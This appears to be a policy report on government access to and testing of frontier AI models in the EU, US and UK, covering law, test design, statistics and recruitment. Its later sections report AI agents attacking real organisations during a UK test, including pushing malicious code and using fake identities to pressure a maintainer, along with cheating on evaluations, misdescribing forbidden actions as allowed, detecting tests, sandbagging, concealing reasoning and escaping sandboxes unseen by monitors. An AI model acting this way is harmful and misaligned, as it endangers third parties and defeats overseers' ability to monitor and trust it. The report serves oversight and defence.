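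Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had voluntarily provided documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which drew on Euronews.

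In November, three months after its first requests, the Commission was still gathering basic facts about the incidents. Uuk reported that officials asked the two companies how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what each company had changed as a result.

That pace is partly due to the law, which lets officials checking compliance test a model only after they have found the documents insufficient. In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that officials could "in extreme cases" restrict, withdraw or even recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Two months later, campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers were still urging EU leaders to follow up the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines. The Commission had apparently not yet publicly used its power to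 demand access to a model.

### Whether the Act covers unreleased models

The AI Act may not cover the models that caused some of this summer's problems. Its definition of a general-purpose model (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. The developer's duties to document a model, test it and report serious incidents apply only to models that meet that definition.

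Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal commentary, calls this a structural gap, arguing that the legislators had a finished, static product in mind, while the models that escaped this summer were in internal tests. Constantin reported that lawyers made a similar point to the press in October, saying the research exemption puts testing out of the Act's reach.

The Commission evidently reads its powers more broadly. In its first requests it asked, among other things, whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot escape. It can reasonably ask that of a company with products on the European market, because the answer shows how the company manages risk. The exemption also seems less likely to cover GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model in the July incident, than the experimental model that escaped with it. But no court has yet decided whether officials can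 demand to test a model that its developer has never sold.

If the narrower reading is right, the EU's strongest rights of access begin at about the time a model goes on sale. The Commission could demand the weights of a released model but might have no right to see its successor before launch. It could still try to block the launch through interim measures, but it would need preliminary evidence of an infringement, which is hard to collect without access.

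Some American states are trying to regulate AI before it is deployed. Huxiu's commentary notes that development as well as deployment triggers Illinois's AI safety law, but that the main disclosure duties in the new state laws still apply at deployment. Lawmakers have covered earlier work mostly through risk assessments of internal use and yearly outside audits.

### Executive Order 14409 in the United States

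The US federal government asks for early access but doesn't require it. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a voluntary framework for developers to share their strongest models, and classified tests of how good AI models are at hacking.

A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides after consulting other officials. The NSA handles signals intelligence and protects the most sensitive government networks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA both set the standard and apply it.

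If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The government helps choose these partners, which can include companies that run critical infrastructure. They receive the model early so they can strengthen their defences.

The government's 30-day window was a compromise. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The window ends when the trusted partners get the model, so the public launch may come later.

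The order leaves two large gaps even if every developer cooperates. Only hacking ability counts towards the threshold, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The order also doesn't specify how much access officials should get, which could range from the model's weights to only an interface with every safeguard switched on. The framework may settle this, but the White House has not published the version it finalised in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

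The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes agreements under which Anthropic and OpenAI would share major new models with NIST before and after release. The agreements did not include other frontier developers or require the government to tell the public about its tests.

A developer that refuses to take part breaks no rule under the order, which states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. The Congressional Research Service warns that coverage could have gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. Officials also may not know about an unreleased model until its developer asks them to assess it.

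In June, OpenAI, Google and others were submitting their latest models for government review, and the White House publicly urged Meta, the most visible holdout, to do the same (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*). In September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

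Companies may also cooperate because they fear something worse. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities, though it doesn't explain the legal basis. It suggests that Congress consider how such actions affect companies' willingness to comply with the order. A company that has seen a rival forced to suspend a model may find a 30-day review easy to accept. But this pressure depends on who is in office and how they feel about a particular company, so neither developers nor testers can plan around it.

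### Voluntary agreements in the UK

The AI Security Institute (AISI) gets access to models through partnerships with their developers. It recently expanded its partnership with Google DeepMind through a research memorandum of understanding. Such memorandums record what both sides intend to do, but don't normally create legally enforceable duties.

AISI's partnerships cover research and pre-release testing. No British law gives the institute a right to access models, so the developer decides whether to share each one and which version to provide. The developer also decides how early testers start, how long they have, and whether they can remove the safeguards, read the model's full reasoning or train it further.

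Voluntary access can work well. AISI had tested Mythos by April 2026, when ministers warned businesses about AI-assisted hacking. At that point the EU was still months away from any power to compel access. Voluntary access can also be flexible. If a test produces a strange result, researchers can ring the developer and ask for a different version, whereas the Commission has to specify the means and conditions of access in a formal decision.

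When access is voluntary, a company that shares one model can withhold the next. Anthropic reportedly did this in September, when it decided to withhold its latest model from AISI a few months after sharing Mythos. The institute could only negotiate, ask ministers to apply pressure, or wait for a public release and test what customers received.

Giving testers late access to a model can have much the same effect as refusing it. Testers who get a model three days before launch can run automated tests, but they can't run an experiment comparing how people perform with and without the model's help. The developer could truthfully say that the government had tested its model before release, even though the testers had no time to look for the danger that worried them most.

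### The staff and secure systems that access requires

Even a strong legal right of access depends on officials who know what to request. When the Commission demands access, its decision must name the technical means, tools and components that the developer has to provide. It can also set minimum speeds.

Suppose testers want a model to attempt 50,000 hacking tasks, and each attempt uses 200,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. The test needs ten billion tokens, which takes about a week at a million tokens a minute. If the developer limits the testers to 50,000 tokens a minute, the test takes about 20 weeks, far longer than the 30 days in the American order. An official who has never run such a test might accept the lower limit without realizing that it makes the test impractical.

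The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing, Mätzler reported. About 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. The office can also consult its scientific panel of outside experts, which the European Commission called to a special meeting on 9 October to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of models.

Officials can't request a document or access to a model that they don't know exists, but staff inside the companies can tell them about it. The AI Office has a confidential channel for whistleblowers, who could report a worrying internal model or a test result that a developer left out of its reply.

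Deeper access also creates security problems for the government. Keeping a copy of the weights on a government server creates another place from which they could be stolen. The Commission has asked developers how they prevent such theft, and it would need adequate protections of its own before taking a copy. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding sensitive details about models could also attract attackers. Trump's order therefore makes access subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider threats, and outside experts who work for the Commission must have suitable security procedures.

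Officials can test a model on the developer's servers instead of holding a copy. The developer may then be able to record their questions, and if those questions later entered its training data, the next model would score better without being any safer. The Commission can require developers to switch off such logging. The problem is greater for the American tests because the questions may be classified. The government would have to run the model on its own secure machines or find a way to use the company's machines without revealing the tests.

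The Commission can request documents from developers, but it may not be able to tell whether their answers are true. The campaigners who wrote to EU leaders in November pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including how much computing power a developer used and how its models performed in tests. To check computing power, officials would need records from the developer's data centres and staff who could interpret them. They would also need to be able to repeat the tests to check the reported results.

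## How a government tests a frontier model

Government testers usually have a few weeks to answer questions about a new model, such as whether it could help criminals shut down a hospital's computers. They can meet that deadline only if they have done most of the work before the model arrives. By the end of 2025, AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems in fields including cyber-attacks, chemistry and biology, and its published accounts describe this work.

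### Choosing the harm and writing the tasks

Testers first choose which harms to test for, because no institute can test for everything. In its first year, AISI built tests for cyber-attacks, chemical and biological misuse, AI agents acting on their own, weak safeguards and effects on society. To choose well, officials need specialists who know how real attackers work and where they get stuck. A model may add a lot of danger by getting a beginner past the step where most give up, whereas repeating what every hacker knows adds little. Some of this knowledge is secret, so the specialists often need security clearance. AISI considers the ability to use such knowledge a particular strength of state testers.

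Testers then design tasks based on the harm, each with a clear pass or fail. In cyber security they often set "capture the flag" exercises, in which they hide a piece of data in a simulated computer system and ask the model to retrieve it. A computer can check the answer instantly. AISI has a suite of 96 short cyber tasks covering skills such as finding flaws in software and breaking codes. It also has cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out a whole attack step by step.

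Testers can rarely measure biological capabilities this directly, because a successful test could produce a design for a pathogen. Instead, they ask the model written questions about laboratory work, give it long planning tasks, or watch people do harmless laboratory exercises that need similar skills. Long written answers need to be graded, and if another AI model does the grading, someone has to check its marks. AISI has published a statistical method for doing so.

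All these tasks are stand-ins for the real harm. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that passing a task gives a lower bound on a model's ability, since the model can do at least that much. The model's score also supports a statistical prediction about other tasks drawn from the same set. But it is much less clear what the score predicts in a different setting, such as a hospital network where staff are watching for intruders.

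Writing the tasks is slow. Specialists have to invent them, engineers have to package them so that a model can attempt them, and other people should solve them to confirm that a solution exists. AISI's first test suites took thousands of hours. Testers also need to keep the tasks out of models' training data. This is presumably why NIST's new testing programme, which Kelley (2026) described in July in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, grades models on exclusive data.

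### Building a secure test environment

Testers run an AI agent in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment that limits what it can reach, and give it tools such as a command line. For cyber tests they need servers, controls on network traffic, virtual machines that they can wipe after each run, and a log of everything the agent does. Security engineers have to build and maintain all of this, and classified tests also need a secure facility.

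Keeping information from an agent in a sandbox is hard, as is keeping the agent inside. In April 2026 AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its own research platform. AISI reported that, despite the initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, worked out who one of its operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. An agent that can learn that much can probably also tell that it is being tested.

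### Drawing out the model's full ability

Models often fail tasks they can do. They may misread the instructions, lack a tool, run out of computing power, or refuse. Elicitation means removing these obstacles so that failures reflect the model's limits rather than the test's. Engineers rewrite prompts, supply better tools, ask the developer to switch off its filters, allow more attempts, and sometimes train the model further. This work requires people who know how models behave. It also takes time, and because attackers may have months to find what works, testers who stop early will understate the danger.

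Test results depend heavily on how much computing power an agent can use on a task, which most evaluations cap. AISI found that raising the cap changed the agents' measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve, and how fast frontier models seemed to be improving. A finding that a model cannot do something may therefore reflect the cap the tester set.

Fully eliciting a model's abilities can take a lot of computing power. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a digital signature scheme. HAWK was a candidate for an American standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 of model use. A tester who had stopped after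 an hour might well have concluded that the model could not do cryptographic research at this level.

No institute can spend that much on everything. At $100,000 a task, a 50-task test would cost $5 million for a single model. Testers have to choose which tasks to spend the money on, usually those where the model comes close to succeeding or where success would worry them most. AISI has released a related tool called optstop, which keeps running a test where the result is still uncertain and stops where the estimate is already precise or stable enough.

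### Comparing the model with people

A minister can learn little from a score of 40% without knowing how well people do on the same tasks. To set a baseline, testers pay people of known skill to attempt the tasks under similar conditions, and record how many succeed and how long they take. They can also estimate the time, which is cheaper. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete "The Last Ones", a range that simulates an attack on a company's network. Timing ten experts on it would take about 200 hours of work from people whose skills are scarce. But any error in the estimate carries over to claims about how many hours of expert work a model can do.

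A baseline shows whether a model can match a person. Officials often also want to know how much more a person could do with the model's help, which a human-uplift trial measures directly. The organisers recruit people with the relevant level of skill and randomly assign them to two groups. One group can use the model and the internet, while the other can use only the internet. Both groups attempt the same task, and graders mark the results without knowing which group each person was in. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' results.

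Such trials need many participants. Suppose that 20% of novices complete a laboratory exercise without the model and 40% complete it with the model. With 30 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about –3 to 43 percentage points, so the organisers could not rule out that the model made no difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, they would need about 80 people in each group. Paying all 160 participants £200 a day for two days would cost £64,000, excluding the laboratory, supervisors and graders.

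Expert red-teaming costs less than that and needs less preparation. Specialists try any method they like to get dangerous help from the model or to break its safeguards, and they can follow promising leads, which a fixed test can't. The time they take can also be a measure of how strong the safeguards are. AISI's red-teamers found a "universal jailbreak", a general way round the safety rules, in minutes in one generation of model and in several hours in a later one, roughly 40 times as long. They still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. Failure would have shown only that these testers couldn't find one in the time they had.

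| | Automated tasks | Expert red-teaming | Human-uplift trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost** | High to build, usually low to repeat | Specialists' time for each new model | High each time: participants, premises, supervisors and graders |
| **Speed once prepared** | Hours to days | Days to weeks | Often months |
| **What a positive result establishes** | The model can do tasks of this kind by itself | A skilled person can defeat the safeguards or obtain dangerous help | The model makes people better at the task |
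| **Main weakness** | The tasks may not resemble a real attack | The result depends on who tried and for how long | Volunteers may differ from attackers, and newer models may appear before the trial ends |

An institute with limited money would sensibly run automated tasks on every important model, put red-teamers on the ones that score highly, and keep uplift trials for the few questions that a decision depends on. It would also start a trial well before a launch, using a model similar to the one being launched, because the trial is unlikely to finish between early access and release.

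### Running the trials: two published comparisons

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes AISI's automated testing of open-weight and closed models. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It left out the other 26 tasks in its suite so that it could compare the results with older ones. Of the 70 tasks, 18 suited a technical person with little security experience, 25 someone with one to three years in the field, 19 someone with three to ten years, and eight an expert with more than ten.

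Even if every attempt had reached its token limit, one model would have used 875 million tokens. At a million tokens a minute, that would take less than 15 hours, so running the trials takes less time than the rest of such a campaign.

GLM-5.2 did about as well on these tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The result for GLM-5.2 held at all four levels of difficulty, but the evidence is weakest at the top level, which has only eight expert tasks. A single task that one model always solves and another never does adds 12.5 percentage points to the gap between their scores.

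AISI also ran each model about ten times on "The Last Ones", a cyber range with 32 steps and some 20 machines, with a limit of 100 million tokens a run. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released a little under seven months before it. It kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 until the eleventh step and then stalled. V4-Pro did not get as far as Sonnet 4.5, a model from seven months earlier that was not at the frontier. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has few ranges. The ranges also lack the active defenders and security tools that an attacker would meet in a well-protected company.

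At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length range run cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Ten Opus runs cost about $850, far less than the salaries of the people who built the range. Low prices also increase the danger, because an attacker who can try hundreds of times for the price of a laptop doesn't need a model that succeeds often.

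AISI made no special effort to draw out the open models' full ability and says it probably underestimated them slightly. The true gap may therefore be smaller than the four to seven months it measured, which would give defenders less time to prepare.

The American centre, then still called CAISI, tested the same models more broadly. In April 2026 it evaluated V4-Pro on benchmarks from five domains and put it about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). It combined the results on a scale where a 200-point lead triples the odds of solving a given task, which would raise a 50% chance (even odds) to 75% (three to one). In July CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was about six months older.

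V4-Pro was five months behind on AISI's short cyber tasks, more than seven on its range, and eight across the American centre's five domains. These figures may all be right, because the tests measured different things and compared V4-Pro with different rivals. A minister who hears that a model is "eight months behind" needs to ask which tests produced the number. Institutes are only beginning to develop shared testing practices. An international network of them finished its first joint guidance on evaluation in July, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

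### How certain the result is

Suppose that a model passes 20 of 50 tasks. Its score is 40%, but a different set of 50 tasks of the same kind would probably have given a different score. The standard error, which measures how much the score would typically vary, is the square root of *p*(1 – *p*)/*n*, where *p* is the share of tasks passed and *n* is the number of tasks:

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 50) ≈ 0.069, or 6.9 percentage points

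A 95% interval reaches about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, so it runs from roughly 26% to 54%. The model may be able to do anywhere from about a quarter of such tasks to just over half. Because *n* is under a square root, the testers need four times as many tasks to halve the interval's width. If the model passed 80 of 200 tasks, the interval would run from about 33% to 47%.

Letting the model try the same 50 tasks four times each would help much less. If it always solves 20 of them and never solves the other 30, the testers learn nothing more about tasks outside the set from the extra attempts. Repeated attempts are still useful for measuring how reliably the model solves each task.

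A model that fails every task in a test may still be able to succeed occasionally. After 50 failures out of 50, testers can be 95% confident only that the model's true success rate on such tasks is below about 6%. After 200 failures out of 200, that upper limit falls to about 1.5%. Even a 1% success rate might be enough for an attacker who can make thousands of attempts.

These calculations matter for the US government's voluntary 30-day testing window. The tests cover hacking ability (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026), which is well suited to automated tasks. Testers with enough computing power can easily run 200 tasks instead of 50 within the month, because many copies of the model can work at once, but writing the extra 150 tasks is harder. If each takes 20 hours to invent, build and check, they would take 3,000 hours in total, or four weeks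 of full-time work for 19 people.

The tasks therefore have to be ready before the testing window opens, and even then a month is a short time. Testers might spend three days connecting the model to their systems, ten on elicitation, a week on the main trials while red-teamers work in parallel, and four days checking the results. That leaves six days for the developer to fix any problems and for the testers to check the fixes. If the model arrives a week late, or the developer changes it halfway through, those six days are the most likely to be lost.

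### Reporting the results and retesting

Testers have to write for two audiences. The developer needs enough technical detail to reproduce a failure, including the model version, the tools it had and a record of what it did. Ministers need to know what the model can do, how sure the testers are, and who should take precautions. Neither a table of scores nor a warning without numbers is enough for them. Whoever writes the report needs to understand both the statistics and the minister's decision, and someone with security training must check that it contains no instructions attackers could use.

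After the developer has made changes, the testers repeat the relevant tests. Suppose that 10 of 100 attacks got past the safeguards before the fix and 4 of 100 new attacks got past them afterwards. This drop of more than half could be due to chance, because the 95% interval for the improvement runs from about –1 to 13 percentage points. The testers need more attacks to be confident that the fix worked, and some of them must be new, because a developer can easily block the exact prompts in a report without fixing the underlying weakness.

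Testing should continue after release. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, points out in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that Anthropic had added a 24-hour review before using the model widely inside the company, yet the most worrying behaviour emerged only in later, monitored use. Long tasks on real networks are hard to reproduce in a brief test. The institute still considers testing before release necessary, but thinks control should depend mainly on gradual release, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. If the institute is right, a testing body needs access to a model for months or years, and enough staff to keep testing old models as new ones arrive.

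### AISI's July 2026 incident

Testing dangerous abilities can itself be dangerous. In late July AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. It ran a challenge 122 times using seven models, with the developers' misuse filters switched off, and let the agents use the internet so they could download tools. In ten of the runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent went beyond the test and acted against real people and organisations.

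AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented false identities to pressure its maintainer, who recognised the code as malicious and rejected it. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it admits that several cases came close to causing harm and that preventing it depended on human vigilance.

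A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions in one sustained effort, and a handful occurred in other runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected. Only one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs was affected.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so none of them broke out of its sandbox to get online. The institute had accepted that risk with weaker models and says it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, and errors in the set-up led some to believe that they could not solve the challenge within its rules. Others misbehaved even though they had everything they needed to solve it.

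AISI had already seen a milder warning. On 21 July, a week before it discovered the incident, it published a study of cheating in its cyber tests. In one test, an error had made the task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. AISI reported that the attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

The July behaviour began on the 25th, and AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on the 28th. Staff stopped all the runs within about an hour of the alert, which limited the danger. But the team had relied on general security monitoring. It had no system to monitor the agents as they worked, and such a system might have blocked their actions three days earlier.

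Similar accidents have happened in private testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems. An outside partner had built the tests and told the models that they had no internet connection, but a configuration error had left them connected. This was an oversight, whereas the government's mistake was a deliberate choice that had become out of date. In both cases, the safety of strangers depended on how the model behaved.

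Finding out how often this had happened took considerable computing power. When iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI had scanned about 40,000 old test records containing nearly four million messages. Anthropic searched 141,000 records, missed some that mattered, then widened the search to about 481 million and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. An institute can run such a search only if it has kept complete logs.

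AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests while its staff worked on improvements with support from the National Cyber Security Centre. It now requires a positive reason for giving an agent internet access, monitors tests while they run, and has changed how it designs them. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explained that most testing resumed around 1 October. The interruption lasted about nine weeks, long enough to miss two of the American 30-day windows in full. A second institute or a spare test environment would be very useful during such an interruption, even if it looked wasteful in an ordinary month.

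AISI (2026) argues that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. Engineers can put copies of useful software inside a closed network, let agents reach only approved addresses, and have a monitor stop a run automatically. Each restriction makes the test less like a real attack, in which nobody limits the attacker's tools, so a safer test may understate what the model can do. Better engineering costs money and can reduce this conflict between safety and realism, but it probably can't remove it.

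### Why the work keeps getting harder

A test is useful only while some models fail it. In May 2026 a newer version of Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before, in three of ten (Shah 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Those were AISI's only two ranges at the time. They can still distinguish weaker models from one another, but they will soon be of little use for assessing the strongest. A replacement has to be harder, so experts take longer to build it, models take longer to run through it, and human baselines cost more.

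Testers also have to work out whether a model passed without cheating. AISI found cheating in all its cyber evaluations, and its counts are minimums because its automated monitor will have missed some cases. Testers could not rely on asking the models instead, because the models described their own conduct as wrong in fewer than half of the cases and often presented forbidden actions as allowed, The Decoder reported. Testers therefore have to read the records of a test as well as its scores, or at least check the software that scans the records.

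Models may also recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI says that its newer models often can, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Small inconsistencies can reveal a test, such as a mismatch between a simulated company's files and its emails. Making the simulation more convincing takes more time and more realistic data. A model might also fail on purpose to appear harmless, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI has compared ten methods of catching this in an exercise where some models were hiding their ability.

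Bad behaviour is also harder to interpret when a model thinks it is being tested. After the July incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the test in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when a model has written that nothing is real. This seems right, since the model was attacking real people in July.

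For the past few years, testers have learned a good deal from the reasoning that models write out before they act, but this reasoning is becoming a less reliable source. In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to map how oversight might weaken. By December the institute had measurements, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent were weakening, some faster than expected.

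One of their experiments used mathematics problems to measure how much a model can work out without writing anything down. According to the Chinese news site iFeng (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six. Recent models were also better at leaving a particular subject out of their written reasoning when told to, though they had difficulty keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. The researchers tested only models that had been told to do this, so the result doesn't show how often models hide things without being told to.

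In another experiment, the researchers told models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of attempts by Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model, which was tested without its normal safeguards, refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, which suggests that a stronger sandbox makes escape harder and monitors more effective.

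OpenAI's researchers expect the trend to continue. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that better basic training and some design changes helped a model to reason without writing, and that later training by trial and reward could make it better at controlling what it wrote. They call their measures of both abilities imperfect proxies, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

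AISI still regards monitors as a core defence. But testers who can no longer trust what a model writes will have to rely more on how it behaves in longer, more realistic tasks and on its internal calculations. Studying those calculations requires access to the model's weights and researchers who can interpret the results.

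## Recruiting and keeping technical staff

Many of the people best able to test frontier models work for the companies that build them. A government that wants to run its own tests has to hire some of these people or train others to their level, and then keep them long enough to be useful.

### The specialists a testing team needs

In the summer of 2026 the AI Office invited applications for about 40 posts enforcing the AI Act. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) lists ten kinds of technology specialist, including people who can train large models, protect their weights from theft, break their safeguards or audit the companies that make them. The office also wants people who understand both AI and a particular danger, such as biological weapons.

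Testing also requires biologists, chemists and statisticians, who can't easily do one another's work. A machine-learning engineer who can get a model to perform at its best may not know which laboratory steps beginners fail at, and a biologist who knows this may not know how many volunteers a trial needs.

Lawyers have to turn a technical finding into a decision that can survive a challenge in court. The AI Office asks its legal officers for a law degree, two or three years' experience in a field such as competition or product safety, and knowledge of the legal problems AI raises. The AI Act is too new for any lawyer to have long experience enforcing it.

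Few candidates meet all the conditions for a technical post. Suppose, for illustration, that 2,000 EU citizens have the research skills to test a frontier model. If one in ten would consider a government job, and one in four of those would live in Brussels, only 50 remain. Some of them will know nothing about biology or security, and others will want more money than the office can pay.

People who follow the EU AI Office's hiring describe a shortage of European AI experts, though the real numbers are unknown. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the European think tank Interface, told Transformer for its autumn 2025 article *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* that very few AI experts hold European nationality, and that many of those who do have moved to the United States for higher pay.

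An employer can also hire for general ability and teach the specialist skills. In a July 2026 job advert, *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*, the AI Security Institute asked for a very good software engineer who was drawn to security, and promised mentoring to a recruit without a long career in it. This widens the pool of candidates, but experienced staff have to spend time teaching.

The new engineer's tasks included building alerts and response plans for tests of AI models. Applications closed on 19 July, six days before AISI's testing incident began. AISI lacked live monitoring, the kind of safeguard it was hiring people to build, but one vacancy doesn't explain the incident.

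### Salaries and shares

AISI pays its technical staff well by the standards of the British civil service. Most offers for the July post fell between £65,000 and £145,000. Each salary is an ordinary civil service base plus a "technical allowance". At the top level, the allowance adds £70,395 to a base of £74,605.

The employer's pension contribution is 28.97% of base salary, excluding the allowance. Someone on £145,000 including the allowance therefore gets a contribution of about £21,600 a year, compared with about £42,000 if the same rate applied to the full salary.

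The AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist* advert offers the same total pay at two of these levels, but base salaries are about £5,800 lower and allowances are higher by the same amount. It is probably the older of the two adverts, in which case later rises in civil service pay have increased pensions but not total pay.

AISI's pay still compares well with what some other employers offer researchers who want to work in the public interest. In June 2026 The Alan Turing Institute was offering £70,179 to £85,000 for a two-year post that required security vetting. AISI's third level starts at £105,000, though the jobs may differ in seniority.

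The AI Office pays less. Transformer reported that the office's 2025 job adverts offered the equivalent of $55,000 to $120,000, though EU staff pay little tax on their salaries. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that these would be good salaries in almost any other sector. Most specialist posts in the 2026 call are in Function Group IV, the top grade for contract staff.

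Most white-collar US federal employees are paid on the General Schedule, which had a top rate of $195,200 in 2025. NIST, which houses CAISI, uses broader pay bands with about the same ceiling. The top salary at Britain's AISI is almost identical, at about $196,000 using the exchange rate Transformer used in 2025.

| Employer | Yearly pay | Shares in the employer |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, technical posts (2026) | £65,000–£145,000, or about $88,000–$196,000 | None |
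| AI Office (2025 adverts) | About $55,000–$120,000, lightly taxed | None |
| US General Schedule (2025) | Up to $195,200 | None |
| Leading AI companies (2025) | Packages of $1 million or more for many technical staff | Often a large part of the package |

The last row is based on Transformer's report that technical workers at top AI companies can "easily" earn seven figures. A package of $1 million is about five times the most that AISI pays and more than eight times the most that the AI Office offered. Transformer also mentions packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, but only a few famous researchers get those, so they are a poor guide to what an engineer gives up by joining a government team. The reports also don't separate salary from shares, which affect recruitment differently.

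Suppose an engineer at an AI company earns £300,000 a year and was granted shares worth £1.2 million when she joined, a quarter of which become hers each year. If she took a job at AISI for £135,000, she would give up £165,000 a year in salary, a gap that a government could narrow with a bigger allowance. She would also give up £300,000 a year in shares at their original price, and a government has no shares to offer.

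The shares also make it expensive for her to leave before she has received them all. If their price triples in her first two years, the half she hasn't yet received will be worth £1.8 million, more than 13 years of the AISI salary, and she will lose all of it if she resigns then. But the price may fall instead, and shares in a private company can be hard to sell, whereas the government salary is certain.

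The difficulty of recruiting technical staff may be near its worst now. Anthropic and OpenAI are preparing to list their shares, according to an article by Kristo Lehtonen of the Finnish fund Sitra, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Employees have a strong reason to stay until the listings. Afterwards, some may be rich enough to take a government job without worrying about the salary, and governments could plan to recruit them then.

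### Slow hiring

The AI Office takes several months to hire someone. Risto Uuk, who leads EU policy and research at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that some candidates take other jobs while they wait.

The procedure for the 2027 posts explains part of the delay. Candidates had to register in the EU's general recruitment database and send the AI Office a separate form by 8 September 2026. When a post becomes vacant, officials search the forms for the best matches. They may then ask those candidates to sit a multiple-choice test and attend an interview, but passing both doesn't guarantee an offer.

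The vacancies will arise throughout 2027, so a person who applied on the last day could wait from four months to more than 15. An AI company could make the same person an offer long before then.

Senior posts have taken even longer to fill. More than 100 days after the AI Office began work, the Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* criticised the office for having neither a head of its safety unit nor a lead scientific adviser. The think tank argued that these two people would set the office's direction. Transformer reported in autumn 2025 that both posts were still empty, although applications for the adviser's job had closed in December 2024.

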